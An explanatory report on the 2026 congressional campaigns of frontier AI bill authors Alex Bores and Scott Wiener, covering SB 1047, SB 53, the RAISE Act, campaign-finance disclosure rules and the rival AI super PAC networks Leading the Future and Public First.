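# Frontier AI bill authors running for Congress in 2026: Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and the AI super PACs

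## The two bill authors, their districts and campaign-money rules

In 2026, two Democratic state legislators ran for US House seats that long-serving Democrats were giving up: Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, in Manhattan, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator, in San Francisco. Each had written a frontier AI law and steered it through his legislature. Such laws put safety or disclosure duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models. Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter campaign-finance law, reported in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers and a few of their executives and investors had given more than $180 million ahead of the midterms. Some of the industry's money paid for attacks on Bores and some paid for his defence, and people in politics and the industry still disagree about whether writing such a bill helps or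 hurts a Democrat.

### The candidates

Bores is a former computer engineer who worked for Palantir, which builds data and AI systems for companies and government agencies. He quit during Donald Trump's first term, citing concerns about the company's work on immigration enforcement, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). In October 2025 he entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring.

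Wiener had been in elected office longer. Ballotpedia's *Scott Wiener (D) and Connie Chan (D) advanced from the top-two primary* (2026) records that he sat for five years on the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, before he won his state Senate seat in 2016. Bloomberg Government's *Pelosi’s Retirement Throws Open Race for San Francisco Seat* (2025) reports that he launched his House campaign in October 2025, two weeks before Nancy Pelosi, who had held the seat since 1987, announced on 6 November that she would retire.

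Bores and Wiener each authored their bill. An author, called the prime sponsor in New York, introduces a bill and steers it through the legislature, while a cosponsor adds a name in support. The printed text of Bores's bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), lists about forty sponsors, with Bores first and Micah Lasher second. Lasher became Bores's main rival for the nomination in Manhattan, so voters who liked the law had more than one candidate to choose from.

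### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, reached the governor of California in 2024. According to The Verge, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt after the initial training). Their developers, and the firms supplying the computing power, would have had to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The bill would also have set up a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the work. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would also have needed to be able to switch off any model under their direct control if things went wrong, a requirement that drew much of the attention.

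Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because he objected to using a model's size and cost as the trigger for regulation. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also complained that the bill's standards did not depend on where a system was used, so a large model would face strict standards even when doing something trivial. He did not dispute the bill's aim. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

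Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. It still selects developers by computing power and revenue but requires much less of them. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must issue a transparency report with each new model. The law lists topics the framework must cover but sets no other standard for its contents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls this a "very light-touch approach". Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use only in-house. The law protects employees who warn of such risks and starts planning for a public computing cluster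 called CalCompute. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Late amendments had narrowed it, including by dropping independent audits that were to begin in 2030, and critics would later fault Wiener for those concessions. The Senate approved the final bill 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it a year to the day after the veto. California thus became the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

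New York's legislature had already passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required developers to publish a safety protocol, but it also required them to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Most importantly, it forbade a large developer to release a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That clause would have let the state sue over the release itself, whereas SB 53 covers only what a company publishes, reports or promises.

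The clause did not survive negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. She proposed replacing the whole bill with the wording of the California law, and legislators then bargained some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump's executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (known as preemption), according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She formally signed the June text, on condition that the legislature amend it in the new year. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repeals the June version outright.

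| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act after the deal with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Model trained with over 10²⁶ computing operations, and yearly revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
| Scale of harm covered | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
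| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Never took effect in this form | 1 January 2027 |

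New York's amended act kept some provisions that California's SB 53 lacks. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, and large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its costs. Bores told voters that he had passed the strongest AI safety law in the country. That claim is defensible for the final text, but the act is only slightly stronger than SB 53 and, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower section.

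### Two seats that Democrats decide among themselves

New York's 12th district covers upper and midtown Manhattan and is among the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country. A Republican has no realistic chance there in November, so whoever wins the Democratic primary goes to Congress. Only registered Democrats may vote in the primary. In February 2026 nine candidates were running, including Lasher and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family with a large social media following.

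The San Francisco district where Wiener is running is equally safe for Democrats. Kamala Harris won 82% of its vote in the 2024 presidential election, and Pelosi beat her Republican opponent that year by 81% to 19%. California uses a top-two primary for Congress, in which all the candidates appear on one ballot and the two leaders advance to November whatever their party. Eleven candidates, eight of them Democrats, ran in the primary on 2 June 2026. Wiener and Connie Chan, a member of the Board of Supervisors, advanced. They eliminated candidates including Saikat Chakrabarti, a former software engineer who had worked for Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

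Wiener's decisive contest was therefore a general election between two Democrats, open to every registered voter in the district, including Republicans and independents. Bores ran in a crowded primary open only to registered Democrats, where a modest shift of votes towards one rival could decide the result. Any comparison of the two results has to account for these differences.

### How money reaches a race, and what the public learns about it

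Donations to a candidate's own campaign are called hard money, and federal law caps them. For 2025–26, an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, with the primary and general elections counted separately, according to *Contribution limits* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the law. Corporations may not give to federal candidates at all, according to the Institute for Free Speech's *Campaign Finance Fact Sheet for Journalists* (2017). The campaign lists its donors in public filings.

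A super PAC is a political committee that may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies and trade unions but may not contribute to candidates. It spends its money on independent expenditures, which are advertisements or other messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate and are made without coordinating with any campaign. The law does not limit how much it can spend on them.

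The third vehicle is the 501(c)(4) group, a "social welfare" non-profit named after a section of the tax code. It may buy its own election advertisements or give to a super PAC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* states that electing candidates cannot be its primary activity. It generally does not have to disclose its donors.

Spending becomes public much faster than the names of the donors behind it. Up to the 20th day before an election, a super PAC that has spent $10,000 or more on a race must report the spending within 48 hours of the advertisement's appearance. After that, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*. The super PAC names donors of more than $200 only in its regular monthly or quarterly reports. A non-profit that buys advertisements itself must meet the same 48-hour and 24-hour deadlines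 and also file quarterly reports, according to the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5*. Since a 2018 court ruling, quoted in FEC guidance, it has had to name donors of more than $200 who gave for political purposes or to further such advertising, but not those who gave for its general work.

A donor's name can go undisclosed. Suppose a hypothetical investor, Ruth Hale, has $1 million to spend on keeping an Assembly member out of Congress.

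1. On 1 June, three weeks before a primary on 23 June, Hale gives the $1 million to a 501(c)(4) group for its general work. No public filing records the gift under her name.
2. On 5 June the group gives $1 million to a super PAC.
3. On 10 June the super PAC puts an attack advertisement on television. The notice on the screen names the super PAC. By the end of the next day the super PAC has told the FEC how much it spent and against whom.
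4. On 20 July, if the super PAC files monthly, its report on June's donations comes out. It lists the non-profit as the source of the $1 million.

Hale's name disappears at the second step, when the non-profit is listed as the donor, and it doesn't appear in any later filing. If she had given the money directly to the super PAC, the July report would have named her, though still four weeks after the vote. A lawyer for the Campaign Legal Center says in the group's *Secret Donors Behind Some Super PACs Funneling Millions into Midterms* that the arrangement is lawful unless the non-profit is acting as a straw donor, or a front for the real giver.

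Some money in the AI races took this route openly. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that funds two super PACs, and the gift was reported immediately. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* covered the gift and noted that federal contractors may not donate to super PACs directly.

The FEC could not enforce these rules in the last weeks of the campaign because it needs four members to hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, and in October 2026 it had two, as CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported. Garrett (2025) explained for the Congressional Research Service that the rules still apply during such a gap, that the Department of Justice can still bring criminal cases, and that the commission can act on violations once it has enough members again. The filings are still the best record of who paid for what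 in both races, but they leave out donors like Hale.

Bores narrowly lost the primary on 23 June, after the industry-funded super PAC Leading the Future attacked him and groups partly funded by Anthropic defended him. Wiener, who also had the support of donors favouring binding AI safety rules, beat Chan in November. Did writing a frontier AI bill help or hurt either candidate, or did voters decide on other grounds?

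## The case for opposing bill authors: Leading the Future

AI investors and executives set up Leading the Future in August 2025 to elect candidates who favour light regulation of AI and to defeat candidates who don't. Three months later, its leaders named Bores their first target. They argue that state AI laws slow American companies in a race with China. They want Congress to set one national rule instead, and they promise to campaign against politicians who try to block it.

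### The argument for one national rule

The network set out its case in a launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The network argued that AI already helps people work more efficiently and that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI infrastructure, but that lawmakers could deprive the country of those gains by "unduly constraining or delaying" development. It therefore promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and the people who support them. It would begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

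Two political strategists run the network. Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes them as saying that "a vast force" wanted to slow the spread of AI, keep American workers from its benefits and "erect a patchwork of regulation". They said their network would be "the counterforce going into next year".

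They use "patchwork" to mean a different set of AI rules in each state. A developer usually releases a model to the whole country at once, so it must either satisfy every state or withhold the model from some customers, and the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. The network's best example is the original RAISE Act, under which New York could have sued over a model's release even if California and Congress had no objection. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that with the wrong policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", and America's economic strength and security with it.

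The patchwork argument is weaker against the two laws that governors signed. New York's amended act copies California's thresholds, so the same companies have the fullest duties in both states, and they can probably afford two sets of paperwork. The launch statement also includes no estimate of how long state laws have delayed any American model, or of what China has gained from the delay. The argument is stronger when applied to future laws, because nothing obliges the next state to copy California.

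### Which federal rules the network would accept

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The House passed it in 2025 as part of a larger bill, and the Senate removed it after objections from both parties. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, told CNBC that both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing" (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026).

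Vlasto says he wants federal rules, not just an end to state ones. He told CNBC that the network favours a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI", and that Congress should act while the technology is still young. Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* that he and Moffatt had earlier promised to judge candidates by their commitment to a national framework that creates jobs and "protects the safety of users, families, and communities". According to CNBC, the network and its safety-minded rivals both want to protect children online. These goals don't specify what a developer would have to do or what would happen if it didn't.

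The network's position on the RAISE Act is a better guide to the details it would accept in a federal law. Vlasto told CNBC that the network does not oppose state laws as such, and cited its support for the act as an example. It supports the version Hochul negotiated, which still requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If the network can accept those duties in New York, it could presumably accept them nationally.

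CNBC reports that the network spent against Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter bill. On that account, it objected to the provisions Hochul had removed, chiefly the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the much larger fines. The two sides are also closer on preemption than one would expect from their advertising budgets. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the rival group Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal approach. The two sides disagree about how much Congress must require of developers before it overrides the states.

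### Donors and committees

The launch statement named as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm have given the lead super PAC a total of about $50 million, and the Brockmans have given $12.5 million each. Perplexity gave $100,000, according to a complaint that Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed with the FEC. Conway gave $500,000 to one affiliate, and a company that appears to belong to Lonsdale gave $250,000 to another. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, where Bores used to work. One investment firm and one couple supplied nearly all the money in the network's public filings, although the network presents itself as a coalition of the AI industry.

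Reports of the network's fundraising total vary widely, partly because of what looks like double counting. Campaign Legal Center puts it at more than $125 million, as does Koltai's Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). The complaint's list of donors reaches that sum by including $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from each of its two founders. But the network raised $50.8 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and Axios reported another $25 million for the first quarter of 2026. Together that is about $75 million, close to the $75.1 million listed for the lead super PAC by Citation Needed, a project tracking the technology industry's political money. The lower figure also fits the super PAC's account balance, since by the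 end of March it had passed $23 million to affiliates and still held about $51 million.

The network has announced higher totals of more than $100 million at its launch and more than $140 million by April 2026. The difference may be unpaid pledges or money held by the network's non-profit, which doesn't publish its donors.

| Part of the network | Kind of group | What it does | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
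| Leading the Future | Super PAC, registered 15 August 2025 | Collects large donations and passes money to the others | About $75 million by March 2026 |
| American Mission | Super PAC, registered 20 August 2025 | Advertises in Republican races | $20 million from Leading the Future; $250,000 from Lonsdale's company |
| Think Big | Super PAC, registered 15 October 2025 | Advertises in Democratic races | $20 million from Leading the Future; $500,000 from Conway |
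| American Mission Florida | State committee | Supported Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida | $3 million from Leading the Future in early 2026 |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) non-profit | Runs issue advertising for federal rules | Donors undisclosed |

The division by party lets the same donors appeal to two audiences that are hostile to each other. Koltai found a Think Big advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and an American Mission advertisement calling Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI. Koltai notes that the super PACs on the safety side also tailor their advertisements to each party.

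Build American AI does talk about AI. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising between October 2025 and spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), and seemed ready to target politicians who wanted to regulate AI at the state level. In late November it began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws. Its director, Nathan Leamer, claimed "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach, according to a CNBC report that Newsio reposted as *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

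OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, that it doesn't direct the network, and that no outside political group represents its views. Its public position on state regulation also seems to differ from the network's. Stan (2026) writes in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that in September 2026 OpenAI's top strategist was describing the state-by-state route as "reverse federalism" while its president helped to fund a super PAC working for preemption. The company and the network are therefore legally separate and differ partly on policy, though many reports of the Manhattan race call the network's money OpenAI's.

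### The Delaware companies

Think Big and American Mission disclose their main donors but reveal very little about whom they pay. By the end of April 2026, 96.8% of Think Big's spending had gone to Lantern Production Consultants, and 94.4% of American Mission's had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and give mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either.

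The sums have since grown. The Intercept, a news site, calculated in October that the network had put more than $30 million through the two companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of its article. The separate figures are $21.3 million for Lantern and $17.4 million for Summit Ridge, or nearly $39 million in total.

Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC on 5 May 2026 that the super PACs were using Lantern and Summit Ridge to pass money to contractors they should have named. A super PAC must report the name of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the amount and the purpose, but it need not always list the firms that its contractors pay in turn. In a 1983 opinion, the FEC excused a campaign from listing them because its media firm was independent, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign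 Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge don't meet these conditions. It found no other client for Lantern, and none for Summit Ridge outside the network. Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, television time, direct mail and payment-processing fees, an improbable range for a new company with no public presence.

The FEC has punished something similar before. Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate, admitted paying a phone-bank company through his media firm to hide his campaign's link to the company, which had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a complaint about another political committee's contractors, partly because they thought the disclosure duty applied only if the company the committee paid directly had merely passed the money along. Campaign Legal Center thinks that reading is wrong. If future commissioners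 adopt it, the outcome will depend on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge did any work of their own, which outsiders can't tell from the filings.

It is also unclear why the network would want to hide its contractors. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that some firms may not want to be known for helping opponents of AI regulation, or may fear losing clients in one party for working with a network that also supports the other. Leading the Future didn't answer The Intercept's questions, though it had earlier told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC has too few members to rule on the complaint, so the allegation remains unproven.

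### The Fairshake model

The network's leaders took their method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto was a Fairshake spokesman when he joined Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a huge amount of money, then spending it to punish candidates who opposed the industry on regulation and to help allies or potential allies in both parties.

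The strategy of opposing bill authors depends on having the money first. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to CNBC. A fund of that size can influence politicians before it spends anything, because every candidate knows the money could be spent in their race. Leading the Future announced its $100 million before it had named an opponent.

The group then picks someone to oppose. Fairshake, for example, spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat, in the US Senate primary. Opposing a prominent candidate in a large state is expensive, but other politicians are sure to hear about the campaign.

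The ads can be about any issue that moves voters, because the message about regulation is meant for politicians, who will learn who paid for the ads from filings and news reports. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs now routinely run ads unrelated to their industries. In the Manhattan primary, the ads were about immigration and health care.

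A group can take credit when a candidate it opposed loses. Porter lost to Adam Schiff. In November, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a cryptocurrency critic whom Fairshake had also opposed, lost his seat. Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, and CNBC attributes the law to Fairshake's spending. Campaign Legal Center says the AI donors are now "closely tracking" this approach.

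Porter's defeat is weak evidence that this kind of spending changes votes. She faced a strong rival from her own party and might have lost even without Fairshake's $10 million. The spending can still influence other politicians if they believe it beat her, and nobody can prove that it didn't.

Leading the Future's record calls for the same caution. By early July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, pointed out to Fortune that AI super PACs mostly support sitting members of Congress, who nearly always win (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Opposing Bores was a harder test of the network's strength because he held no seat in Congress and faced a crowded field.

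### The pledge to oppose Bores

Bores heard about the plan on 16 November 2025. As Bores (2026) recalled in The Nation, a caller told him that an AI super PAC had made him its main enemy and would spend "millions" against him. About three weeks later the network said it would spend at least $10 million, but it ended up spending about $8 million.

Vlasto and Moffatt announced the decision on 17 November. They accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's edge in AI, according to another CNBC report, which Newsio reposted as *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). Hochul had not yet signed the legislation, the RAISE Act, so it still contained the ban on releasing risky models.

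Bores answered that if the donors feared regulation by people who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

The network opposed Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, but not Lasher, a cosponsor running in the same race. Lasher also supports a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted. If the network had only wanted to keep supporters of the act out of Congress, it would have had reason to oppose both men, so its choice suggests that Bores' authorship mattered.

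Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. In this case, he said, the signal is that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. That would help explain why the network opposes authors, who, unlike cosponsors, decide what goes into a bill and whether to bargain it away. This is an outsider's reading of the strategy, but it is consistent with Vlasto and Moffatt's promise of a "counterforce."

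Kovacevich also thinks Anthropic provoked the creation of Leading the Future. Anthropic gave cautious support to an amended SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed other state bills, which he sees as a strategy of regulating AI one state at a time. Without Anthropic's efforts to advance those laws, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." His trade group opposed SB 53, which Anthropic supported, so he isn't a neutral observer of that dispute.

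The timing fits his account, but it fits another equally well. Weeks before the launch, the Senate had rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Andreessen Horowitz wanted. Legislators in several states were writing AI bills, with or without Anthropic's encouragement, and after losing in Congress, the firm had an obvious reason to spend money on influencing who was elected to the next one.

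## The case for authorship as a credential: Bores and the safety-aligned donors

Many of Bores's supporters saw the attack on him as free advertising. They argued that most voters distrust AI companies, so a candidate who has passed a law over the companies' objections can show that he is independent of them, and more voters hear about it when the industry's investors pay to defeat him. Donors worried about AI safety gave to his campaign and to outside groups that could spend without limit on his behalf.

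### A law as proof of independence

Bores was already planning to campaign on AI when the super PAC Leading the Future named him as its target. Tech Brew (2025), which interviewed him just before the announcement, reported that he expected AI policy to help him stand out in a crowded field. Afterward, he called the attack "a badge of honor" in an interview with Zeballos-Roig (2025) for *AI is coming for jobs*, and said that being "on the right side of history" mattered more to him than the super PAC's opposition.

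He divided the public into three camps when he spoke to a panel of journalists in May (The New York Editorial Board, *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress*, 2026). He said about 10% of Americans want AI to go away, and another 10%, represented by Leading the Future, want to "let it rip". The remaining 80%, among whom he counts himself, see both benefits and harms and want a say. The split is his own, but polling gives it some support. In a September 2025 Gallup poll that Zeballos-Roig cites, 80% of adults favoured AI safeguards even if they slowed development. The American Prospect cites polling in which nearly 60% distrusted companies to develop AI safely and 67% expected the government to do nothing meaningful about it. A candidate who had already passed a law might impress people who are that pessimistic about government.

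Bores told Transformer that he was the only state legislator, or one of very few, to get an AI safety bill signed after Trump's order threatening states that passed them. Hochul's changes made this record harder to defend. Asked about the final act, he told The New York Editorial Board that it was the strongest AI safety law in the country and added, "I'm embarrassed by that fact on behalf of the country." That answer let him take credit for the law while blaming others for its weakness. It did not show that he could get a stronger one through the House, where, as Transformer pointed out, he would need 218 votes.

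Bores also benefited from who his opponents were. He described Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman as "three Trump mega-donors", a damaging label in a Manhattan Democratic primary. Our Revolution, a progressive group linked to Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote in its endorsement that the billionaires' spending "tells you everything you need to know". On the day of the network's announcement, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the large technology companies, said the attacks would bolster his reputation on AI safety.

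An attack publicises a candidate's record only if voters connect the two. Leading the Future's first advertisement made that connection by portraying Bores as an Albany bureaucrat whose regulations would handcuff AI companies and cost New York jobs. Its later advertisements attacked him on other subjects, so Bores had to explain to voters why donors were paying for them. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, he compared the donors' $100 million to a venture capital investment, because "their returns could be trillions".

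### Bores's AI platform

In February 2026 Bores published an eight-part AI plan for Congress, with 43 specific points by his count. According to Transformer, it would apply the RAISE Act nationally and restore requirements from the original bill, including independent safety testing. The plan also called for talks with China and other countries developing AI, and for contingency plans, such as a kill switch, in case development turned catastrophic.

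Much of the plan dealt with more familiar problems. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) lists age checks and parental consent for AI tools, a national data privacy law, penalties for malicious deepfakes and protection for residents against higher electricity bills. Companies would have to report job changes caused by AI. A tax on large AI companies would fund an "AI dividend", which Bores set out in more detail in April. He thought Congress had to act before mass job losses and concentrated wealth made such a policy impossible. In Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), he challenged AI companies, whose chief executives had themselves warned of job losses, to show they meant it by supporting the plan.

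A frontier AI bill is mostly about disasters that no voter has experienced. Bores's wider platform connected his work on the bill to jobs, children and household expenses, which voters already worry about.

Bores was friendlier to the industry on data centres than Lasher, who wanted a moratorium. He told The New York Editorial Board that developers who ran almost entirely on renewable energy and paid extra to upgrade the grid should go to the front of the queue for permits. This difference made some people in the industry doubt that Bores was the right target. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reported that Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired to lead its work on "strategic futures", wrote after the primary that one could reasonably argue Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

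### Public First's promise to bill authors

A few months after Leading the Future launched, former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded the Public First network to counter it. Carson's message to politicians was that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", as quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. He told NOTUS that candidates needn't fear "the Death Star" would turn up at their door just because they discussed AI policy. He also said he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public opinion than $100 million and 15%.

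Even if 85% of the public agrees with a candidate, Carson seems to think $50 million of help is needed to reassure politicians, who might otherwise drop the subject before voters could reward them for it. A popular record also does little for a candidate whom voters know mainly from the other side's advertisements.

| Part of the network | Kind of group | What it does | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
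| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) non-profit | Campaigns on AI policy and funds the super PACs | Said in June 2026 that it had raised over $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic; Anthropic gave another $20 million in July |
| Public First PAC | Super PAC for both parties | Collects donations and passes most of them on | About $3.4 million from April to June 2026 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC for Democrats, led by Carson | Supported Bores and Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina | Nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from Public First PAC, April to June 2026 |
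| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC for Republicans, led by Stewart | Supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and House candidates in Texas | $300,000 from Public First PAC in early 2026; smaller gifts from a few Anthropic and Adobe employees |

The network began spending for Bores in February with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the primary, it had spent roughly $12 million on him.

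The $80 million is the group's own figure. It said $20 million had arrived in the previous ten days, and its organisers credited a backlash against the attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million must have come from others, nearly all of them unnamed.

Some of the unnamed donors' money went into elections. By April 2026 the non-profit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. It gave Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million more over the next three months. Voters therefore can't trace about $15 million of the network's election money to a person or company. Transformer found it ironic that Public First Action, whose top demand on AI policy is transparency, was less open about its money than Leading the Future,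 whose super PACs name their donors. The secrecy also weakens the argument for Bores, because an advertisement presenting him as independent of AI companies is less convincing when voters can't find out who paid for it.

A few donors gave directly to the super PACs and are named in filings. The six individuals listed by April included Jan Leike, who leads work at Anthropic on keeping AI systems under human control, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Cohen gave $500,000 and told Transformer that Leading the Future had "motivated me in particular". In the next quarter Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The OpenAI employees were funding opposition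 to Leading the Future, which their company's president was funding.

### The restriction on Anthropic's gifts

Announcing its second donation on 21 July 2026, four weeks after Bores lost, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither donation could be used to influence a federal, state or local election. Many journalists had assumed that the first $20 million, given in February, would pay for campaign advertisements. In April a reporter asked whether that gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, and a spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned the restriction before. By the company's account, its own money did not pay for the advertisements for Bores,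 though money from its executives and employees helped pay for them.

The restricted gift could still help the network's election work indirectly. Lawyers have usually understood the limit on a 501(c)(4) group's election work to mean that less than half of its spending can be political. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $20 million on public education, it could spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections and stay within that limit.

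The line between education and campaigning is also unclear. Public First Action ran an advertisement that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and asked viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Because the ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, it might not count as political activity under tax rules. Before April, politicians who read that Anthropic was behind the network had reason to expect more money from a fast-growing company. Transformer wrote that this misunderstanding had probably helped Public First look like a match for Leading the Future, and that without Anthropic's money for elections it might be "a paper tiger". The amount the network later spent on Bores suggests it found plenty of other donors.

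In April Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a committee that can give directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it and may each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### The policy dispute and Anthropic's interest in it

Preemption is the main dispute between the two networks. In February, Anthropic (2026) described the priorities it shared with Public First Action: disclosure by frontier model developers, export controls on AI chips, rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks, and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards".

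Bores also wants national rules, and told The New York Editorial Board that if Leading the Future sincerely wanted them, "they'd be supporting me". But when an interviewer asked whether states should be able to pass stronger regulation than Congress, he replied, "In most cases." Leading the Future wants uniform rules that states could not exceed.

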